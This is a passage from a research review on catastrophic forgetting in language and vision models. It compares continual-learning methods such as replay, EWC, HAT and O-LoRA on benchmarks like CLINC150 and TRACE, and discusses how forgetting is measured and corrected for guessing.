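The similarity to vision ends on the long-tailed datasets, MAVEN and WebRED. BERT with replay reaches 86% of the joint-training score on CLINC150, but only 57% on MAVEN and 52% on WebRED. Joint training can cope with uneven classes, since it scores 99.81% on MAVEN. Providing the task label reduces the gap between replay and joint training to 5 points on CLINC150, but still leaves a gap of about 36 points on WebRED.

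Replaying stored examples is a poor way to remember a rare class. Suppose replay stores 1,000 examples, picked uniformly at random from all those seen so far. WebRED has 31,441 examples, so a class with 15 of them would have, on average, about half an example in the store. Many rare classes would then disappear from training once their task was over. Storing a fixed number of examples per class would help, but training would then repeat the same few sentences many times.

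Long-tailed data hurts DER++ more than it hurts plain replay. For all five models in the class-incremental setting, DER++ outperforms replay on CLINC150 but does worse than replay on both long-tailed datasets. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that its extra penalty, which keeps the network's raw scores close to their old values, is less robust than simply replaying examples.

The evidence about rare classes comes from comparing three datasets, and WebRED also has more classes and tasks than CLINC150. A cleaner test would remove examples from some CLINC150 classes and repeat the experiment. Still, the effect is large and appears in all five models. The effect matters for the comparison with computer vision because CIFAR-100 is balanced, so scores on it don't measure how the same methods handle uneven data.

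### Forgetting inside BERT

Sequential fine-tuning could damage the features that BERT's 12 layers compute from a text, or it could leave them intact and damage only the classifier on top. To find out which, Wu and colleagues used a probe, a simple test of what information a layer still holds. They applied the nearest-class-mean rule from the previous section to each layer's features and counted how many test items it classified correctly. A layer can score well on this test even if the classifier no longer predicts the right classes.

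BERT's probe scores were clearly lower after sequential fine-tuning than after replay, DER++ or joint training, in the middle layers as well as the last one. BERT had therefore lost some of its features along with its classifier, whereas the frozen image networks could forget only in the classifier.

The pattern varied between models. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *Comparing Prior Learning Language Models In Continuous Learning*, a summary of the study, replay mainly improved the classifier in RoBERTa and GPT-2, while in XLNet it also improved the twelfth layer. ALBERT's inner layers were more fragile than those of BERT and RoBERTa, possibly because ALBERT's layers share the same weights. This would fit the old idea that sharing causes interference, but ALBERT is also by far the smallest of the five models, which could also explain the difference.

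The probe favours the model because it computes the class averages from labelled test items, including the item it is classifying. Its scores show how well a layer still separates the classes, but a real system would need labelled examples of the old classes to use that separation.

### Why EWC and HAT do badly on text

On images, EWC fails without the task label, but on text it fails even with the label. On Split CIFAR-100, it scored 76% with the label, close to joint training. On CLINC150, BERT with EWC scores 41.71%, ten points below sequential fine-tuning and far below joint training, which scores 97.07%. Across the five models and three datasets, EWC scores below sequential fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 cases.

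Researchers have proposed several causes, which explain different parts of the problem. In *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Ke and Liu (2022) stress inter-task class separation, the difficulty of telling apart classes that the model never saw together. Van de Ven and colleagues suspected the same cause in their image tests, and two of their results support it. Like replay, A-GEM stores 100 images per class, but it uses them only to block training steps that would raise the loss on old tasks. It scores 20.38% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, little more than half of replay's score, so preventing damage to old skills solves only part of the problem. Another method trains a separate generative model for each class and compares all the classes at test time. It reaches 46.83% with no stored images, three points below joint training, although it uses up to three times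 as many weights.

In both fields, class separation explains the scores models get without a task label. It doesn't explain BERT's 41.71%, because BERT was given the label, which limits the choice to ten classes.

Ke and Liu also point to the output layer. In task-incremental tests on images, each task usually has its own output units, but a language model that generates its answers uses a single output layer, covering its whole vocabulary, for every task. The right output for one task can then be wrong for another. Ke and Liu give the example of a customer who writes that a product sucks, which is praise for a vacuum cleaner and a complaint about most other things. A model that isn't told which product is meant cannot get both right, even if its weights are well protected. The argument is sound for models that generate text, but Wu and colleagues used a classifier with a unit for each class,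 so a shared vocabulary did not cause their result.

A third difficulty is that EWC needs old data to estimate how important each weight is, and people who download a language model usually do not have the text it was pre-trained on. Ke and Liu note that they therefore cannot compute which weights matter for that earlier learning. A weight that the model needs for French grammar but not for sorting bank customers' requests would get an importance near zero, and EWC would let it change freely. For this reason, many systems freeze the language model and train only small added parts.

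The missing pre-training data must limit what EWC can protect, but no experiment here measures how much forgetting it causes. It is more directly relevant to the loss of general abilities than to BERT's loss of CLINC150 classes, because Wu and colleagues had the data to compute importances for every CLINC150 task. It may still have affected those classes indirectly. Without the pre-training data, EWC had nothing to protect during the first task, so BERT's general features could change before any penalty applied. The small image network avoided this because its lower layers were frozen, which may explain part of the gap between 76% and 42%. Nobody has yet tested this by running both networks with and without freezing.

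HAT has different problems. A fixed network can run short of free units as tasks accumulate, and Ke and Liu add that the reserved parts make it hard for one task to benefit from another. When given the task label, HAT beat sequential fine-tuning in 9 of the 15 cases, but it never scored above 48.67% and took longer to train. However, Wu and colleagues found that HAT was the only method with positive forward transfer, meaning that earlier tasks helped with later ones. Pre-training may also limit HAT, since it has already put all of the network's units to use before HAT closes any, but this is a conjecture.

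### Tests on models that write

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of protection on two models that write text, Google's Gemma-2 9B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Both are much larger than the 2022 classifiers, which could only choose from a list. The researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, a common method for large models that freezes the original weights and trains added matrices.

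The main benchmark, TRACE, is a sequence of eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each. The tasks are very different and include Chinese stance detection, code completion, arithmetic and simplifying German news. The second benchmark, MedCL, has ten biomedical tasks that are more alike but have different sets of labels. O-LoRA, one of the methods compared, is related to HAT. It gives each task its own added matrices and keeps them at right angles to the earlier ones. SI and MAS penalize changes to important weights, as EWC does, but measure importance differently.

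All scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are averaged over three training runs. The first three columns are for Gemma on TRACE.

| Method | Just after learning | Change by the end | Final score | Gemma, MedCL, final | Llama, TRACE, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 56.4 | −18.5 | 37.9 | 48.2 | 55.6 |
| EWC | 58.4 | −6.0 | 52.4 | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| SI | 57.2 | −6.3 | 50.9 | – | – |
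| MAS | 58.2 | −8.7 | 49.5 | 46.6 | – |
| Replay, 2% of old data | 57.7 | −4.4 | 53.4 | – | – |
| Replay, 10% of old data | 57.6 | −3.6 | 54.2 | – | – |
| O-LoRA | 64.8 | −2.1 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

EWC does much better here than it did with BERT. For Gemma on TRACE it removes about two thirds of the forgetting, and it comes close to replaying 100 examples from each earlier task. Replaying 500 adds little. (In a 2025 test on Chinese grammar correction, *CL²GEC* also found that a larger store did not always help.)

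The success does not carry over to the other two tests. On MedCL, EWC finishes with a slightly lower score than sequential fine-tuning. On Llama, it reduces forgetting from 5.1 points to 1.4, but the model also learns each new task less well, so the final score rises by only 0.8.

EWC may have done well on TRACE because the benchmark's tasks are so unlike one another. A request to complete Python code cannot be mistaken for one to simplify German, so the input identifies the task as a label would, and EWC has always done best with task labels. Ke and Liu make a similar point about text tasks that are easy to tell apart. On MedCL, EWC changed neither the learning nor the forgetting by much. One possible explanation is that its penalty was too weak, since Ning and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on TRACE and kept it for MedCL.

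But a stronger penalty also makes the model learn new tasks less well. When Ning and colleagues raised it a hundredfold for Gemma on TRACE, the model kept 99% of what it had learned on each task, but its average score just after learning fell from 58.4 to 41.2. They suggest that individual weights are the wrong thing to protect, because each one takes part in many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one task interferes with learning the next.

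To test this, Ning and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to a single concept. A typical neuron in Gemma contributed to 500 to 1,350 of these features. The researchers then took the 5% of neurons that mattered most for each of two tasks and trained a simple classifier to predict which task a neuron belonged to. It scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, which is no better than guessing. With features instead of neurons, it scored 0.87 to 0.88. They also estimated that protecting one task's neurons would constrain another task's features 91–96% as much as the protected task's own. Protecting features directly reduced this to 43–61%.

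These measurements give the explanation some support, but they don't establish how much of EWC's trouble it accounts for. Ning and colleagues selected the neurons by their Fisher information and the features by how active they were, so part of the contrast may come from the selection. They also built a penalty on features that stores no old data, but on TRACE with Gemma it scored 53.9, only 1.5 points above EWC and within the variation between training runs. They ran neither test on an image network. If the weights of image networks are just as mixed, that mixing cannot be why EWC works better there.

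The results for O-LoRA suggest that HAT's basic idea can work on language models if each task gets new weights instead of a share of the old ones. O-LoRA has the highest TRACE score for both models in the table. On MedCL it beats sequential fine-tuning by less than three points, because it learned the new tasks less well. It also accumulates more matrices with every task.

Memory use is another reason why weight penalties are rare in work on large models. In these experiments, EWC stored 6.5 gigabytes of old weights and importances per task, even though LoRA trained only about a tenth as many weights as the model contains. For a model with 27 billion trainable weights, Ning and colleagues put the figure at 216 gigabytes per task. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how often to repeat old material, ran EWC on small image networks but left it out of its main language-model experiments, citing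 the resources required.

Ning and colleagues did not include joint training, the upper baseline, so their results don't show how far any method falls short of it. They also scored the models only on the tasks in the training sequence, so they did not measure whether Gemma and Llama kept the abilities they had before the first task, which developers usually worry about losing.

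## Which studies show large language models forgetting?

The clearest evidence comes from studies that test a language model's general abilities, train it on something else and then test it again. Two early studies of this kind drew on the same collection of training tasks. The first mixed some old data into the new training and found almost no forgetting, while the second left the old data out and found a great deal.

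### A model that kept almost everything

In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) took T0, a model already trained to follow written instructions on 50 datasets, and taught it eight more tasks one after another. These included simplifying a text, writing a headline that contains a given word, composing haiku and answering questions about COVID-19 from memory. Throughout, they replayed 1% of the data from every earlier dataset.

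The version of T0 with 3 billion weights finished with 98.0% of the score it reached when fine-tuned on each task alone, and the version with 11 billion finished with 99.8%. On 12 other datasets, which T0 had never trained on and which were never replayed, average accuracy fell only from 48.2% to 46.6% for the smaller model and from 65.6% to 64.4% for the larger one.

In an early demonstration of forgetting from the same study, Scialom and colleagues taught T0 a single new task without replay, and it catastrophically forgot the 12 datasets. Replaying 0.25% of the old data was enough to keep those scores almost stable, and the amount of replay made no difference to how well T0 learned the new task. With the same replay, T5, the model T0 was developed from, retained the eight new tasks about as well as T0 did, so instruction tuning was not what protected the model.

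The 1% replay used 1,000 examples from each earlier dataset. The 50 original datasets alone therefore supplied about 50,000 old examples, against 100,000 for each new task. About one training example in three was old, a larger share than 1% suggests, and the old examples covered a wide range of skills.

### The same tasks without the old data

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five of the eight tasks, without the replay. The tasks were, in order, simplifying texts, writing sympathetic replies, writing questions that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate and writing headlines. Training used 100,000 examples, three passes over the data and a learning rate (the step size η of the toy model) of 0.00002.

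After each task, Luo and colleagues tested abilities that the training did not cover. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects, along with six reasoning tests and a reading test called RACE. They measured forgetting as a share of the starting score. Write R₀(e) for the score on test e before the training and R_m(e) for the score after the m-th task. For a group of K tests and a sequence of N tasks,

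FG = (100 / KN) Σₑ Σₘ [R₀(e) − R_m(e)] / R₀(e).

Suppose a model starts at 40% on a single test, then scores 36% after the first of two tasks and 30% after the second. Those scores are 10% and 25% below the starting score, so FG, the average of the two drops, is 17.5.

The table shows percentage scores before the first task and after the last, with FG in brackets. BLOOMZ and Alpaca are instruction-tuned versions of BLOOM and LLaMA.

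| Model | MMLU | Reasoning | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-7.1b | 29.42 → 24.83 (13.5) | 52.79 → 47.76 (6.7) | 38.25 → 31.55 (12.0) |
| BLOOMZ-7.1b | 33.08 → 25.61 (18.4) | 59.15 → 49.24 (13.6) | 48.79 → 33.05 (26.8) |
| LLaMA-7b | 37.27 → 24.05 (34.6) | 58.73 → 40.38 (31.3) | 41.36 → 27.62 (31.7) |
| Alpaca-7b | 39.29 → 29.88 (18.1) | 60.11 → 53.68 (7.6) | 44.47 → 37.61 (10.3) |

Every model got worse on all three groups of tests. LLaMA's final MMLU score was about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, so the test could not have shown any further loss.

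FG averages the losses measured after each task, so comparing it with the final loss shows roughly when the forgetting happened. BLOOMZ had lost 22.6% of its MMLU score by the end, clearly more than its FG of 18.4%, so the loss built up over the sequence. LLaMA's final loss of 35.5% is almost equal to its FG of 34.6%. Nearly all of that loss must have happened while it learned the first task, and Luo and colleagues did see a sharp fall at that point.

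Alpaca forgot much less than LLaMA, which suggests that general instruction tuning protects a model against later forgetting. But BLOOMZ forgot more than BLOOM, perhaps because it started with higher scores. Larger versions of BLOOMZ also forgot more than smaller ones, though later studies dispute this pattern. The researchers tested the effect of general data more directly by adding it during the new training. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8% when it trained on the five tasks alone, but only to 30% when the training also included 10,000 of Alpaca's general instructions, so the extra data prevented about 40% of the loss.

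The models also lost some of their bias toward social stereotypes. Luo and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences, one of which repeated a stereotype. BLOOMZ-7.1b assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 65.8% of pairs before the training and in 60.6% afterwards.

### Chat models on TRACE

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the eight-task benchmark on which Ning and colleagues later tested Gemma and Llama. Besides the tasks already described, it includes school science questions, summaries of city council meetings, and statements from the US central bank that the model must classify as favouring tighter or looser policy. Wang and colleagues trained five chat models on the eight tasks in sequence, changing all the weights, and retested them on six general abilities.

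| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Languages (TyDiQA) | Reading (BoolQ) | Common sense (PIQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.6 → 46.4 | 26.1 → 3.5 | 40.2 → 30.1 | 23.5 → 33.2 | 70.6 → 77.9 | 76.2 → 76.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 54.6 → 41.9 | 43.1 → 2.1 | 49.7 → 19.5 | 27.7 → 32.3 | 81.5 → 82.1 | 78.2 → 77.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 51.3 → 49.5 | 23.7 → 3.9 | 43.3 → 39.3 | 22.4 → 33.9 | 78.6 → 77.7 | 77.4 → 75.7 |
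| Vicuna-13B | 56.2 → 37.9 | 36.1 → 2.8 | 51.3 → 35.2 | 24.9 → 36.9 | 82.5 → 83.4 | 78.9 → 77.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.8 → 46.9 | 33.2 → 4.3 | 35.7 → 37.5 | 20.6 → 35.2 | 77.1 → 79.1 | 74.1 → 74.2 |

All five models lost 84% to 95% of their score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. (The study's abstract gives the larger Llama model's starting score as 28.8% instead of 43.1%, but the loss is severe either way.) Scores for answering questions in several languages improved, possibly because TRACE contains Chinese and German. The smaller Llama model's scores fell by only 2.6 points on average, because gains in reading and languages offset most of the loss in maths.

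Maths scores collapsed even though two of the eight training tasks are arithmetic. The models may have learned to skip the steps they needed, because the training answers for those two tasks are bare numbers, whereas the GSM8K test prompts the model to write out its working. Consistent with this, the reasoning score rose after training on the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks.

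Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to add written reasoning to the training answers. The smaller Llama model scored about 13 points higher on GSM8K after training with this method than after ordinary sequential training. Part of that difference may come from training on fewer examples, because the new method used 500 per task and the ordinary training apparently used 5,000.

In a test of instruction following, GPT-4 compared answers from a fine-tuned Llama chat model with those of the original. The fine-tuned model won 12% of the comparisons and lost 58%. A similar comparison on 178 prompts about hateful content mostly ended in ties, so safety hardly changed on this narrow test, though the model could have become less safe in other ways.

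Replay helped with only some of this forgetting. Wang and colleagues replayed 10% of the earlier tasks' data along with some general instructions. The models then kept everything they had learned in the sequence and improved slightly on the earlier tasks, but they scored only 3–8% on GSM8K. T0 had kept skills that nobody replayed, probably because its 50 old datasets contained many similar skills. The data replayed in TRACE covered no comparable range of old skills, and its arithmetic examples had the same bare answers that may have caused the problem.

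### Scores that fall to zero and return

TRACE also shows that a single score can mislead. After the five models trained on the science questions, their accuracy on the central bank statements fell to between 0% and 3%, far below chance. After they trained on the next task, arithmetic, their accuracy on the statements rose to between 36% and 75%, without further training on them.

The cause is probably the format of the answers. *SAE-FD* (2026), a more recent study that uses TRACE, describes a scoring rule that accepts a classification answer only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that has just learned to add an explanation to every answer would be marked wrong even if it chose the right category.

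The same problem may explain some of TRACE's worst results. With LoRA, the smaller Llama model scored 53.5% on the science questions just before it was trained on the final task, which was simplifying German news. Afterwards it scored zero on those questions and on both arithmetic tasks. Its final average over all eight tasks was 12.7%, compared with 48.7% for full fine-tuning. Such a model is useless for answering science questions, but we can't tell from the score how much science it had lost.

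Newer models still forget on TRACE, though Gemma-2 lost far more than Llama-3.1 in the tests by Ning and colleagues. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the 3-billion-weight version of Llama-3.2. They listed the weights that mattered most for each of two tasks, writing summaries and completing code. The two lists had little in common when they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task, but overlapped more when they trained one copy on summaries and then on code.

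Liu and colleagues conclude that learning the second task is likely to change weights that the first one needs. But they found low overlap when comparing two different copies of the model, and high overlap when testing a single copy on both tasks. Lists from a single copy might overlap more even without training in sequence. Testing both tasks on a copy trained on only one of them would show how much of the increase comes from training in sequence.

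### Continued pre-training

The studies so far trained models on instructions and answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained on ordinary text instead. They pre-trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then continued training it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting educational web text.

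Ordinary training on the maths improved the model's predictions on maths but worsened them on the web pages. With LoRA, which many developers expect to cause less forgetting, the model learned less of the maths and forgot more of the original text. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on old text removed most of the forgetting. The model therefore didn't need to forget that much of the old text to learn the new material.

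In a second experiment, Marek and colleagues trained models with only 6 million weights on English until their predictions reached a fixed quality, then on Spanish until they reached the same quality. All the models had learned Spanish equally well, so their forgetting could be compared fairly. Those trained with a lower learning rate had forgotten less English. However, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of training steps, and lowering it below a certain point brings no further benefit.

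These models are far smaller than any that people use, and predicting text is a different skill from answering questions. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues used a more realistic model, a version of Llama-3.2 with a billion weights that had already learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The model became better at Verilog and worse at general knowledge and science questions.

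### Teaching new facts

A developer may want to add facts to a model without changing anything else. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using invented people so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned. They trained a model with 44 million weights on short biographies of 64,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home. Each test sentence described a person in wording the model had not seen for that person, so the model could not succeed by repeating memorised text.

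They then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, with most of the fall in about the first hundred. By then the model had learned almost nothing about the new people, because learning about them took much longer. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial fall. Accuracy on the old people did not drop to zero, so some old knowledge survived.

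The toy model helps to explain why the damage comes so early. In that model, the change to an old output grows with the size of the error on the new example. Zucchet and colleagues found that their language model made confident but wrong predictions about people it had not been trained on, so fine-tuning began with large errors. Fine-tuning had to undo these predictions before the model could learn the right facts, and in the meantime the model's recall of facts about the earlier people got worse.

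Forgetting seems to damage mainly the model's stored associations between names and facts. The feed-forward layers hold many of these associations, while the attention layers determine which earlier words the model draws on. When researchers fine-tuned a language model, its attention patterns hardly changed. A tiny network with no attention, which had learned 8,192 pairs of names and facts, showed the same collapse when it trained on new pairs.

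*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion weights. The researchers taught it 20 invented facts one after another, for example that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, and the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%.

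To test whether varied examples simply make the model store a fact more firmly, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact and then ten more, and changed the training for the first fact and the later ones separately. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
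| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The training for the first fact made almost no difference to the result, while the training for the later facts changed it by nearly 38 points. Retention therefore depended on how much harm the later training did. But even after a model stopped answering questions about a fact, it often still gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning the fact.

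O-LoRA, which did so well on TRACE, made little difference here. On questions that required the model to apply a fact or combine it with others, it scored 46.7%, compared with 44.4% for the same set-up without the right-angle constraint. The updates for different facts already overlapped very little by this measure, so O-LoRA had little overlap to remove.

### The most fragile abilities and the most harmful training

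In these studies, models lose written-out maths most easily, and their instruction following also declines sharply. Both abilities require a whole answer in a suitable form, which training on short or unusual answers can easily disrupt. Scores on PIQA, which tests everyday common sense, changed by less than two points in every TRACE model. Factual knowledge falls in between, with MMLU losses ranging from almost nothing to 18 points.

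This ranking depends on the tests and the new data. Reading comprehension was BLOOMZ's weakest point in the study by Luo and colleagues, which used four-option exam questions, but it mostly improved on TRACE, which used yes-or-no questions. Safety may also be less robust than it appeared on TRACE, since Marek and colleagues cite work by Qi and others showing that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the user does not intend it.

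A high learning rate is the training choice most clearly linked to forgetting, based on the controlled English–Spanish experiment. It may also explain some of LoRA's poor results on TRACE. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA with a learning rate ten times higher than for full fine-tuning and with more passes over most of the datasets, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

The effect of repeated passes is less clear. In the image experiments by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, going from one pass to five greatly increased forgetting. On TRACE, when the smaller Llama model trained on 1,000 examples per task, its final average score rose from 28.6% after one pass per task to 40.4% after five and 42.6% after ten. But one pass over so few examples is only about eight training steps, so the model had barely begun to learn the tasks. These scores also cover only the eight tasks, so they don't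 measure how extra passes affect the model's general abilities.

Narrow training data harmed models in several of these studies, including the bare arithmetic answers in TRACE and the repeated statements about invented facts. Unfamiliar content matters too. Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on details about 128,000 people, most of whom appeared so rarely that the model got only about half of their details right. Fine-tuning on these half-known people raised the model's accuracy on them to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse that fine-tuning on new people had caused.

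## Do the two fields measure forgetting in the same way?

The two fields mostly measure forgetting differently. Image benchmarks score a model on the tasks it learned during a sequence of training tasks, while many studies of large language models score abilities the model had before the sequence began. A language model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Studies also differ in how they treat lucky guesses and answers that a scoring program can't read, and these choices can change how severe the forgetting looks.

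### Scoring the sequence or the earlier abilities

Average accuracy and backward transfer, the usual scores in computer vision, cover only the tasks in the sequence. This is reasonable for a network that starts with little or no training, since it has nothing else to forget. A chat model has a great deal to forget before its first new task, so Wang and colleagues gave TRACE an additional score. They test M general abilities before the sequence and again after the t-th task, and average the changes:

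ΔG(t) = (1/M) Σᵢ [R_t(i) − R₀(i)],

where R₀(i) is the starting score on ability i and R_t(i) is the later one. The table shows both kinds of score for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which started at 54.6% on MMLU (knowledge) and 43.1% on GSM8K (maths).

| Training | Final average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer | Average change in six general abilities | MMLU at the end | GSM8K at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
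| All weights, no protection | 49.9 | −7.0 | −13.3 | 41.9 | 2.1 |
| LoRA, no protection | 28.0 | −36.5 | −7.8 | 50.6 | 24.7 |
| All weights, with replay | 56.6 | +0.4 | −9.3 | 47.7 | 3.0 |

By the measure that vision researchers use, the model with replay has forgotten nothing. It has also lost 7 points on MMLU and almost all of its ability to solve written maths problems. The two measures even rank the methods differently. LoRA has by far the worst backward transfer but the smallest loss of general abilities. The same reversal between LoRA and full fine-tuning occurs with Vicuna-13B, though not with the three smaller models. (Wang and colleagues divide the summed changes by eight tasks, where the formula given earlier would divide by seven, so their backward transfer figures are slightly too small.)

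*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports the two scores separately on TRACE. It finds that continual-learning methods often reduce general abilities. These methods include O-LoRA, which did well on TRACE's own tasks in the tests by Ning and colleagues. The paper's method, GainLoRA, reduces general abilities less.

Both fields have exceptions. Li and Hoiem retested their image network on the large dataset it had learned first, and Wu and colleagues scored BERT only on the classes in the sequence. But Split CIFAR-100 doesn't test whether a pre-trained vision transformer can still recognise everything it learned from ImageNet-21k. If the backbone is frozen, it obviously can, because its weights haven't changed, but if the whole network keeps training, it could lose a lot that the benchmark doesn't test.

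Researchers can't test everything a language model learned in pre-training, so they rely on samples, and their results depend on which samples they choose. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) set aside four tests and used nothing from them to protect the model. They trained Qwen3-4B to detect opinions in Chinese posts while it rehearsed one older task. Its average score on the four held-out tests fell by 4.0 points, compared with 4.3 without rehearsal. A developer could have learned very little about the rest of the model from a good score on the rehearsed task.

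### Losses that gains cancel out

An average can also hide losses within a single test. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions. Its average accuracy on the held-out tests rose by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

They therefore also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at a fairly high learning rate, its average score fell by only 3.0 points, but retention was 82%, meaning it lost almost a fifth of the answers it used to get right. Its largest drop on a single test was 19.6 points.

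In image classification, a class average is a fair summary of how well a network recognises that class, because one test photograph of a cat, for example, can usually stand in for another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that facts are different, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

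However, some individual answers change by luck. If a model guesses at some questions and guesses differently the next time, it will produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, much like the 3.61% and 3.56% above. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a larger figure. It compares copies of a model saved at different points in training and finds that, on average, up to 25% of a benchmark's questions were solved by some earlier copy but not by the final one. Luck could account for part of this. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, even if it never learns or forgets anything.

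### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues try to remove the effect of luck from multiple-choice tests. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so if the model's accuracy is a, its lucky guesses make up a share

x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

of all questions. The share it really knows is a − x, or (ka − 1)/(k − 1). This is also the most it could possibly forget. With four options, a score of 25% corresponds to no knowledge at all, and a score of 40% to knowing 20% of the answers.

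Let F be the share of questions that change from right to wrong, and G the share that change from wrong to right. (Harmon and colleagues call G "backward transfer", but here it is simply "gains", since backward transfer usually means the net change.) If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy afterwards, their estimate of the changes due to luck is

C = (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The same estimate, C, is used to correct both forgetting (F) and gains (G). Corrected forgetting is F − C and corrected gains are G − C, with negative results counted as zero.

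Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answer becomes right. Raw forgetting is then 10%. The correction is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. The 2025 paper and its later conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), both give "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match the formula, but the error is limited to the example.

A more serious concern is that the formula can leave too much luck in the result. Take a model that scores 80% on four-option questions and that training has not changed at all. On the assumptions above, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses at the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh each time, it will be right the first time and wrong the second on 5% of all questions (26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so it reports 3.7% forgetting in a model that has forgotten nothing. This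 happens because the formula uses the error rate over all questions, while the questions a model had to guess are the ones it is most likely to get wrong later. (With large losses, the error can go the other way, because a model still guesses a quarter of its forgotten answers correctly.)

In practice, the effect of chance that remains after the correction seems to be smaller than this. Harmon and colleagues could find little change in INTELLECT-2 after its extra training, and its corrected forgetting was 1.3%. As a further check in the 2026 version, they ran the models with three random seeds, since a model's answers depend partly on chance, and counted only questions on which two runs agreed, both before and after training. This stricter count rose and fell closely with the corrected one.

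### Forgetting in models that developers release

Most of the studies in the previous section trained a model on a sequence that researchers had designed. Harmon and colleagues instead compared models that developers had released with the versions they were built from. They tested about 30 such pairs, with models of 3 to 32 billion weights, on 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects. They describe forgetting as low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate at 10–20% and high above that.

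The table gives the range of overall results at each stage, corrected for guessing. A base model has had only pre-training. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers, by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning.

| Stage of training | Pairs | Forgetting, % of questions | Gains, % of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pre-training on code or maths | 5 | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
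| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Forgetting is low in 22 of these 31 comparisons and high in only two. In 17 of them, the model gained more answers than it lost. A typical case is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, which lost 8.2% and gained 11.0%. Harmon and colleagues compare this with a list of earlier studies, most of which reported severe forgetting, and conclude that widely used training pipelines cause far less of it than the continual-learning literature suggests. Their conclusion is more convincing because they count every loss, while most earlier studies let gains cancel losses.

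The losses varied by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights lost 25.3% of questions in the "culture" category and 20.6% in "knowledge", but gained 19.3% in maths. The culture category consists of two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so this result does not show that models forget culture in general.

The breadth of the training data seems to explain part of the variation in forgetting. OpenMath2, which trained on a large amount of maths, forgot 28.8%, and two models trained heavily on code forgot 14.9% and 17.7%. OpenThinker2, which trained on a wider mix, forgot 2.9%, but it is also much larger than the others, which may account for some of the difference. Models trained on small datasets forgot little. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between reinforcement learning and training on fixed examples, but those models also differed in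 many other ways.

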